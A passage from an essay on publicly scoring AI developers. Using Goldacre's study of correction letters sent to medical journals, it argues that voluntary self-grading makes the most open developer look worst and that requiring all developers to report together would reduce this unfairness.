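The most serious objection is that public scoring may punish the most open developer. In Goldacre's study of medical journals, for example, he and his colleagues sent a correction letter for every misreported trial. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all five letters it received, at least online. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published none, although 20 of its 22 trials needed one. Somebody who judged the journals by their published corrections would have thought the *New England Journal* had reported every trial correctly.

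Requiring every large developer to answer the same number of questions and publish on the same day would remove much of this unfairness. Some would remain because, as with near misses, the developers that search hardest will report the most failures. Until the requirement covers everyone, a developer that grades itself voluntarily will have a public list of mistakes while its competitors have none.
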